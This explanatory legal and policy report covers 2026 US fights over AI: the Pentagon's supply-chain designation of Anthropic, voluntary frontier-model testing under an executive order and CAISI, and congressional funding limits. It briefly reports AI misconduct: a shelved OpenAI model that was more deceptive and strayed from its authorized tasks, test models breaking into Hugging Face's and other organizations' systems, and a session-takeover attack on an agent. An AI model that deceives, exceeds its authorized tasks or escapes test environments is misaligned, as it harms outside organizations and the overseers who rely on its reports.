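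Much of Lin's evidence came from officials' own words. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." Under Secretary Emil Michael, in the Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

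The memorandum had also claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government stopped relying on the memorandum's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

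Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that Congress was worried about covert attacks by adversaries, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not preparing one. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the intelligence under secretary. Finally, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before it lost the right to compete for federal work.

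Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. They had also told Lin that a contractor could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separation of powers claim that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. She still blocked his instruction because it was retaliation and had come without due process. Another president might therefore be able to tell agencies to stop buying a company's models if he had a lawful reason and followed the right procedure.

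Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she stressed that it is free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other designation. It saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," while the military was in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

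Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act without any bad motive, because the definition depends on what the supplier does. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product to deny its customer a function.

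The majority also relied on the fact that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael said this made him doubt that the software would keep working.

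Some of this evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. One set of refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Still, the majority had a reasonable answer to the point that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. Katsas wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," so the military will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train those.

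The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which were much harder to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. But both courts examined Hegseth's decision of 3 March and Michael's reasons for it, and drew opposite conclusions.

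The judges also disagreed about procedure. The majority held that Anthropic could no longer show harm from the lack of advance notice, because it had later received the Pentagon's evidence and responded, and Hegseth had not changed his mind. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage," and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials dislike. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

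Henderson's reading better fits the purpose of a supply-chain security law, because nearly every software company limits what its product does. The majority has the stronger argument on one point, which is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in 2010. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower definition.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels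 Before*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 act stands until the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### Buying a change in safety policy

Both courts accepted that an agency may insist on a contract term and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. A future administration could use that power to promote safety by requiring pre-release testing of the frontier models the government buys. A developer that refused would lose the sale and find it hard to argue that the condition was a punishment.

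Whether an agency could call a developer that refuses testing a supply-chain risk is much less certain. Refusing a test does not change how a model works, so even the D.C. Circuit majority's definition would not obviously cover the refusal. Officials would have to argue that the developer might build in behavior that disrupts the agency's work, and that only testing could reveal it. They would probably need evidence about the particular model.

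Neither court decided whether the government can use a contract to change how a developer treats its other customers. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court held that the government may set conditions on what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program. A developer could cite that case if an agency demanded that it change its public safety policy or stop advocating regulation. The case would help the developer less against a demand for test results, especially for a model the agency was buying.

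The Pentagon's approach also harms safety testing. If developers expect officials to treat a disclosed limitation as a security risk, they have a reason to disclose less. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of information a careful buyer should want. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

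### Money for the states

Trump has also tried to use federal funding to influence state governments, several of which have passed their own AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution, treaties and federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and agency rules can too when Congress has given the agency that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a memorandum in which George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican citizens, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave him the power to bind those courts.

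Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. It also called for a legislative proposal, since Congress could override state laws directly.

A state law stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge blocks it. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made this harder to prove in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. Government lawyers may do better with objections to particular laws, such as a claim that a required disclosure compels speech.

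In 2021, Congress created a $42.45 billion program to extend high-speed internet access. States expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for construction. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this remainder "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." He also told agencies to review their other discretionary grants. Where the law allowed, agencies could require a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received grant money.

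Congress can attach conditions to grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not so harsh that states have no real choice. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. An agency can add a condition only if Congress gave it the power to do so. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that declined to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized that condition. Courts have disagreed about some narrower immigration conditions because they read the grant statute differently.

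The broadband law has no provision on AI regulation. Commerce can point to its discretion over how states use leftover money, and to the order's argument that conflicting AI laws would hold back services that depend on fast networks. A state could reply that a rule about testing chatbots has little to do with laying cable, and that the state joined the program years before anyone mentioned this condition. The state's argument is stronger unless Commerce can find more specific authority in the statute.

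The order has not stopped states from regulating frontier developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on frontier AI safety about a week after Trump issued the order, and a similar California law took effect on 1 January 2026. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Justice Department created its task force in January, and in April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislature replaced that law in May.

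Commerce did not publish its list of onerous laws by its 11 March 2026 deadline, and it does not appear to have denied any state broadband money over an AI law. It can still put pressure on a state by delaying a decision about the money. A state would find a delay harder to challenge than a refusal, because courts usually review only an agency's final decisions.

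## How does voluntary testing work, and what happens if a developer declines?

An agency can make testing a condition of buying a model. For models it isn't buying, the government depends on developers to volunteer, either through agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, or under Executive Order 14409. A developer that declines breaks no law. But officials can still impose consequences for declining, and they demonstrated one way to do so in June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order.

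### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI's staff access to a model, which may have some safeguards removed so they can see what it can do. The staff test the model and report their findings to the company, which then decides whether to change the model or release it as it is. This can work well when both sides want it to. In 2025, CAISI found a way for an attacker to take over a session of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within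 one business day.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process for models with strong cyber capabilities. It has four steps:

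1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which means secret tests of how capable a model is in cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.
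3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 February and to everyone on 1 March, the government could have it from 2 January. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order, regardless of how much testers could learn in that time.

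Because the tests are secret, a company can't tell for itself whether its model is covered, whereas it could with Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. But the tests measure what a model can do, and a company that hasn't seen them can't train its model to do badly on them.

The order is less clear about who applies the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after describing how agencies should set the threshold, but doesn't specify whether the director also decides if a particular model has crossed it. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

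Only cyber capability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen or often deceived its users.

At the end of the 30 days, the developer can release the model on schedule without fixing anything the testers found. The testers do not approve or reject it. Section 3(c) explicitly disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, and according to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the order invokes no statute that could support one.

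A developer that cooperates fully gets no legal protection in return. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing powers, so the Commerce Department could still send an export control letter about a model that the NSA had already tested.

### How 90 days became 30

The order grew out of officials' alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic shared it with 50 organizations so they could fix their software, then proposed adding 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

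Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May, officials were considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Officials also drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to each covered model for 90 days.

Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a future administration could turn voluntary review into licensing. Politico published the draft the next day, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

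The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly the same, but it cut the 90 days to 30. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "a very small" concession. It probably mattered more than that to developers, because they often release new models every few months and a 90-day wait could have used up much of the time a model stays competitive.

### The unpublished framework

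On 3 August, the White House said agencies had completed the framework by their deadline, but it would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington the next day to review it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes what they saw as a draft, so it may not have been finished.

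The White House was still withholding the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained withheld on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it by early December.

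Trump's order doesn't require publication, and there are good reasons to keep the tests secret. It is harder to justify hiding the rules on which companies may take part, how the government protects their secrets, and how it picks trusted partners, because those rules would be of little use to a hacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules."

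The secrecy also favors large companies. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't plan its testing around them or give investors a reliable release date. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

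*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one leaked detail, that the framework would exempt cheaper models whose developers publish the weights. The exemption is reasonable while such models are well behind the frontier. It would be a serious gap if one of them reached the cyber threshold, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

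### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, is not on the list.

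Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep the model from hacking into systems on its own.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
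- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says Congress or regulators might eventually make these measures binding. It is broader than Trump's June order in that it covers biological risks and problems that arise during training. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send results to the government.

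Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a deception case against a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit.

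The government therefore has three voluntary arrangements with developers, which overlap only partly:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | At least five developers | Not public | Six companies |
| Who does the testing | CAISI | The NSA and other agencies | The company and an outside auditor |
| Main risks covered | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological, chemical and alignment |
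| Can the government delay a release? | No | No | No |
| Penalty for withdrawing | None known | None in the order | None |

### Who decided in 2026

The government has had the most influence over models that are good at hacking. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI instead started with a small group of partners and gave officials their names. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." Around 8 July, the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model the next day.

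OpenAI waited 13 days because of a request it could legally have refused. The framework played no part, because agencies did not finish it until August. A few weeks after OpenAI's wait, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

In September, OpenAI itself decided to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. NSA testers looking only at cyber capability might have had no reason to object.

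While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December, they chose to tell the US government before the public, according to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026). They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

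Both companies acted responsibly in these cases, and OpenAI gave up a launch date to do so. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests unless the company or its staff disclosed it. A less careful developer might have set a lower standard or released the model anyway, and no federal law would have required it to tell anyone.

### What officials can do after a refusal

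Suppose a developer tells the government that it won't share a new model and will release it in two weeks. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no way to stop it. They would have to use powers from other laws, or do things that need no special power:

- They can test the model after its release, as any customer could. By then, attackers can use it too.
- They can demand the company's existing test results under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if it is still in force.
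- They can buy a different model, or refuse to buy this one until someone has tested it.
- They can warn hospitals, banks and utilities about the release.
- The Commerce Department can send the developer an export control letter, as it did to Anthropic.

Officials cannot lawfully punish a developer for criticizing the scheme, as the California ruling for Anthropic illustrates. A developer might also cite *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce companies to punish or suppress speech. The developer would have to show that releasing a model is a form of speech and that the official had threatened the company, not just tried to persuade it.

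Most developers would think about their business before a lawsuit. A company that takes part in the framework has a say in which banks and utilities get its model first, and some of them may become paying customers. It may also learn from the NSA's classified assessments of its model. A company that stays out loses both advantages, and a bank's security team might reasonably ask why it refused.

Officials can also use procurement as leverage, but the government needs the developers too. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those agencies would find it awkward to boycott a leading developer for long.

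Developers face less reputational pressure to take part than they could. Because the White House hasn't published the framework or a list of participants, customers and journalists can't easily tell which companies have declined. A company that took part would also find it hard to prove that the review was demanding.

The greatest pressure to accept testing probably comes from what happened to Anthropic in June. Its customers went 19 days without Fable 5. A government review could take longer, up to 30 days, but it would delay a product that nobody is using yet rather than take away one that customers have built into their work. Most executives would choose the review, especially after the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau reminded companies in July of the tools he could use.

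### Is voluntary testing a good system?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how quickly it started. Agencies had a framework 60 days after Trump's order, while the Commerce Department had not finished its AI reporting rule almost 15 months after Biden's. The NSA director can also change the cyber threshold as models improve, without publishing a draft and waiting for comments.

The government and developers can exchange secrets more easily when both have agreed to the testing. The NSA knows a great deal about how foreign governments break into computers, and the developer knows how it trained the model. A developer may also show more to testers it has invited than to inspectors it is trying to keep out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favors having developers give CAISI access to models with significant new capabilities a few weeks before release. That needs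 no new law, and the institute fears that any mandatory "choke point" would become a political tool for whoever is in power.

Critics argue that a reckless developer has the most to hide and the least reason to volunteer, so the government may end up testing mainly the careful ones. The Congressional Research Service adds that the framework could miss risks if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

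Testing just before release can also come too late, because a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found several cases in which Claude models had got into other organizations' systems from test environments. The first layer of the September accord addresses this danger, but each company applies it to itself.

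Testers who find a serious problem can ask the developer to delay the release, but the developer can refuse. Some supporters consider this a virtue because it prevents officials from blocking models to favor one company over another.

That defense depends on the system being voluntary, and people with very different politics doubt that it is. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from a think tank that generally favors new technology, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime. The essay cited the Fable shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on an AI news site, called the result the worst kind of licensing because officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*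 (2026), a forecast from a geopolitical risk company, warned that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. It imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. It proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

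The critics are right that, after June, a developer with customers abroad and a model that is good at hacking would take a real risk by turning the government down. Their evidence about how the framework itself works is weaker, because both main examples predate it. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that companies still make important release decisions themselves. Outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked for a delay since August, because neither side has to disclose such a request.

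An informal system can be worse than formal licensing for a developer that disagrees with officials, because a company denied a license could usually challenge the decision in court. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6.

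## How does Congress's control of spending limit federal AI testing?

When a developer volunteers a model for testing, the government gets access but still needs money to pay the testers. An agency can't exceed its budget to finish a test, and it usually can't let a company cover the shortfall. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million, about 7% of the $139 million computing cost of the training run in the earlier example.

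### Spending needs its own law

The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." Courts enforce this rule even when the result is harsh. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits because a Navy employee gave him wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay him because Congress had provided the money only for people who met the statute's conditions. If a CAISI official promised without authority to cover a developer's costs of preparing a model for testing, and the developer relied on that promise, it could be unable to collect for the same reason.

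Congress usually funds a program in two steps, which different committees handle. An authorization of appropriations permits Congress to fund the program later and often names an amount, but it provides no money. The appropriation provides the money, and it may be much smaller than the authorized amount. In 2020, for example, Congress authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, appropriators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on that work.

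In June 2026, the House Science Committee took the first of these steps for CAISI by approving a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte of California to put the center into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If the bill became law, a future president could no longer close CAISI by executive order, but the authorization alone wouldn't give CAISI money to hire anyone. CAISI has operated without its own statute so far because NIST already has general authority to do AI research and appropriators have been willing to fund some.

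### Purpose, time and amount

An agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. Congress can't list every expense, so an agency may generally buy something that reasonably helps with the stated purpose, provided that no law forbids the purchase and no other appropriation covers it more specifically. NIST's research money could pay for renting chips to test whether a model can write malware, but not for investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to look into the model developer's exports, because BIS has its own appropriation.

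Congress can also forbid particular uses of money. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on joint work with the Chinese government without special clearance. A similar sentence in an appropriations act could stop the Commerce Department from running a licensing program for AI models, even if another statute clearly authorized the program.

Many appropriations last for a single fiscal year, and an agency can use them only for that year's needs. For example, it couldn't use one-year money in September 2026 to sign a contract for computing that it won't need until 2028. But Congress has traditionally let the money in NIST's research account remain available until NIST spends it. CAISI may therefore be able to carry some funds into the next year, which could help if Congress misses a funding deadline.

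The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to spend or commit money before Congress appropriates it. If NIST had committed all its research money by August, CAISI couldn't sign a $300,000 computing contract in the hope that Congress would pay later, even to test a model it found alarming.

The limit normally applies to the whole account. CAISI could exceed its planned share without breaking the law if NIST had research money left and neither NIST nor the White House budget office had formally made that share a legal limit. An official who violates the act faces discipline, possibly dismissal, and the agency must report the violation to the president and Congress. A knowing and willful violation is a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. Nobody is known to have been convicted, but the prospect of being named in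 a report to Congress makes most officials careful.

### Unpaid help

The Antideficiency Act also bars agencies from accepting "voluntary services," except in emergencies involving human life or property. Congress banned them because agencies would let people work without pay, and those people would then ask Congress for the money, which was hard to refuse.

CAISI could use some unpaid help with testing, but it couldn't build a regular testing staff this way. A retired security researcher, for example, might offer to spend weekends trying to get around a model's safeguards. An agency can generally accept such an offer if the volunteer first agrees in writing never to ask for payment, unless a law sets a salary for the job. Government lawyers distinguish this volunteer from someone who simply starts work and might ask for payment later. A statute also lets agencies take student volunteers.

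The emergency exception is narrow. In 1990 Congress specified that it covers the government's regular functions only if suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. Testing a model that criminals were already using to shut down hospitals would probably qualify. A routine evaluation before release probably would not, even though its purpose is to prevent that kind of attack.

### Money from outside

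An agency may not add to its appropriation from other sources unless a statute allows it, because Congress would otherwise have much less control over agencies. An official who receives money for the government normally has to deposit it in the Treasury, where the agency can't spend it. A criminal law also forbids private employers from supplementing a federal employee's salary for government work, so an AI company couldn't pay a CAISI tester the difference between a government salary and an industry one.

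Several exceptions matter for AI testing:

- **Gifts.** The Commerce Department can accept gifts that help it do its work. Free computing would be useful to CAISI, but taking it from a company whose model CAISI was testing would create an obvious conflict of interest.
- **Fees.** NIST charges for services such as calibrating instruments and can use what it collects to cover their cost. It might be able to charge a developer that asked for a test. Compulsory fees, like those that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, would need a new law.
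- **Joint research agreements.** Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a company can contribute money, staff or equipment to a federal laboratory's research. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment too, but it can't pay the company. NIST used these agreements for the AI safety consortium it set up in 2024.
- **Payments between agencies.** Under the Economy Act of 1932, one agency can pay another to do work for it. The Department of Homeland Security could pay CAISI to test whether a model helps people attack water systems, as long as Homeland Security's own appropriation covered that purpose.

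Free access to an unreleased model is a valuable contribution, and the exception for joint research is the most natural legal basis for accepting it. The exceptions are less useful for covering a testing program's other costs, because developers have little reason to pay for stricter testing of their models, and a payment from another agency only moves money that Congress has already appropriated.

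### Refusing to spend

A president might also want to spend less on testing than Congress provided. After Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programs he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The act requires a president who wants to cancel an appropriation to ask Congress, and lets him withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, he must release the money. He can also delay spending for a few other reasons, such as preparing for contingencies, but not because he disagrees with the program.

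Enforcement of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can sue to release money but has done so only once, in the 1970s. In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel billions in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the act's 45-day review period ended. GAO considers that tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The Court also indicated that the aid groups behind the suit probably could not use the act to challenge him.

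That tactic would work poorly against NIST's research money if that money doesn't expire. But CAISI has a more basic weakness, because its funds come from NIST's research account and not from an appropriation of its own. If NIST spent the whole account on other work, such as measuring quantum devices and fire resistance, CAISI could close even though no one had impounded any money.

### What "up to $10 million" means

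Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The explanatory statement published with the appropriations act describes how Congress expects agencies to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

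"No less than" sets a floor, and "up to" sets a ceiling. NIST would follow the statement if it gave CAISI the full $10 million, and equally if it gave CAISI nothing:

| CAISI | Other AI work at NIST | Consistent with the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $45 million | Yes |
| $2 million | $53 million | Yes |
| Nothing | $55 million | Yes |
| $15 million | $40 million | No, CAISI is over its ceiling |
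| $10 million | $30 million | No, the total is below the floor |

News reports and advocates often say CAISI has a $10 million budget. That is a reasonable guess about what NIST will spend on it, but Congress's wording doesn't guarantee that amount.

The statement also lacks the force of law, because directions in an explanatory statement or a committee report bind an agency legally only if the act itself adopts them. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children that it had funded from a general appropriation. Congressional committees had repeatedly discussed the program in their reports, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the agency because Congress had appropriated a lump sum and had not written the program into the statute.

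In practice, agencies nearly always follow the explanatory statements that accompany spending bills. Federal Budget IQ notes that the 2026 package directs agencies to follow the statement, requires spending plans within 45 days, and forbids cutting a listed program without the appropriations committees' approval. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has been doubtful that committees can legally require their approval for such a change. But agencies have a reason to comply, because they must ask the same committees for money a few months later.

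The committees also depend on agencies to keep them informed. Congress passed the 2026 appropriation in January, so NIST's spending plan was due by about March. On 16 June, *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), described the plan as "under Executive Branch review."

The same presentation puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $11 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling. NIST may be including costs that it doesn't think count toward the ceiling, since the statement limits only money "to expand" its efforts through CAISI. The difference could also come from rounding combined with a different way of assigning overhead. The committees are unlikely to object to a gap this small, but it shows that the $10 million figure only loosely reflects the money CAISI actually has.

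CAISI's allowance has barely changed since it began. In the statement for fiscal 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to establish what was then the AI Safety Institute. Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly repeats the previous year's funding, and wrote no new detailed statement for NIST. For fiscal 2026, it again provided "up to $10 million", though by then developers had released several generations of much more capable models.

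### Cutting NIST while expanding CAISI

In his fiscal 2027 budget, Trump asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding and to cut NIST's. The NIST cut would be 53.8%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, according to the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

That percentage overstates the effect on NIST's laboratories. Of the $993 million reduction, $663 million is money Congress earmarked in 2026 for particular outside projects, many of them construction. Another $175 million was for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. The remaining $155 million comes from NIST's laboratory programs and its own buildings. Laboratory funding would fall by about 14%, which is still a serious cut because NIST's main asset is its scientists.

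Gates and Szakal give the amounts in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST total without earmarked projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

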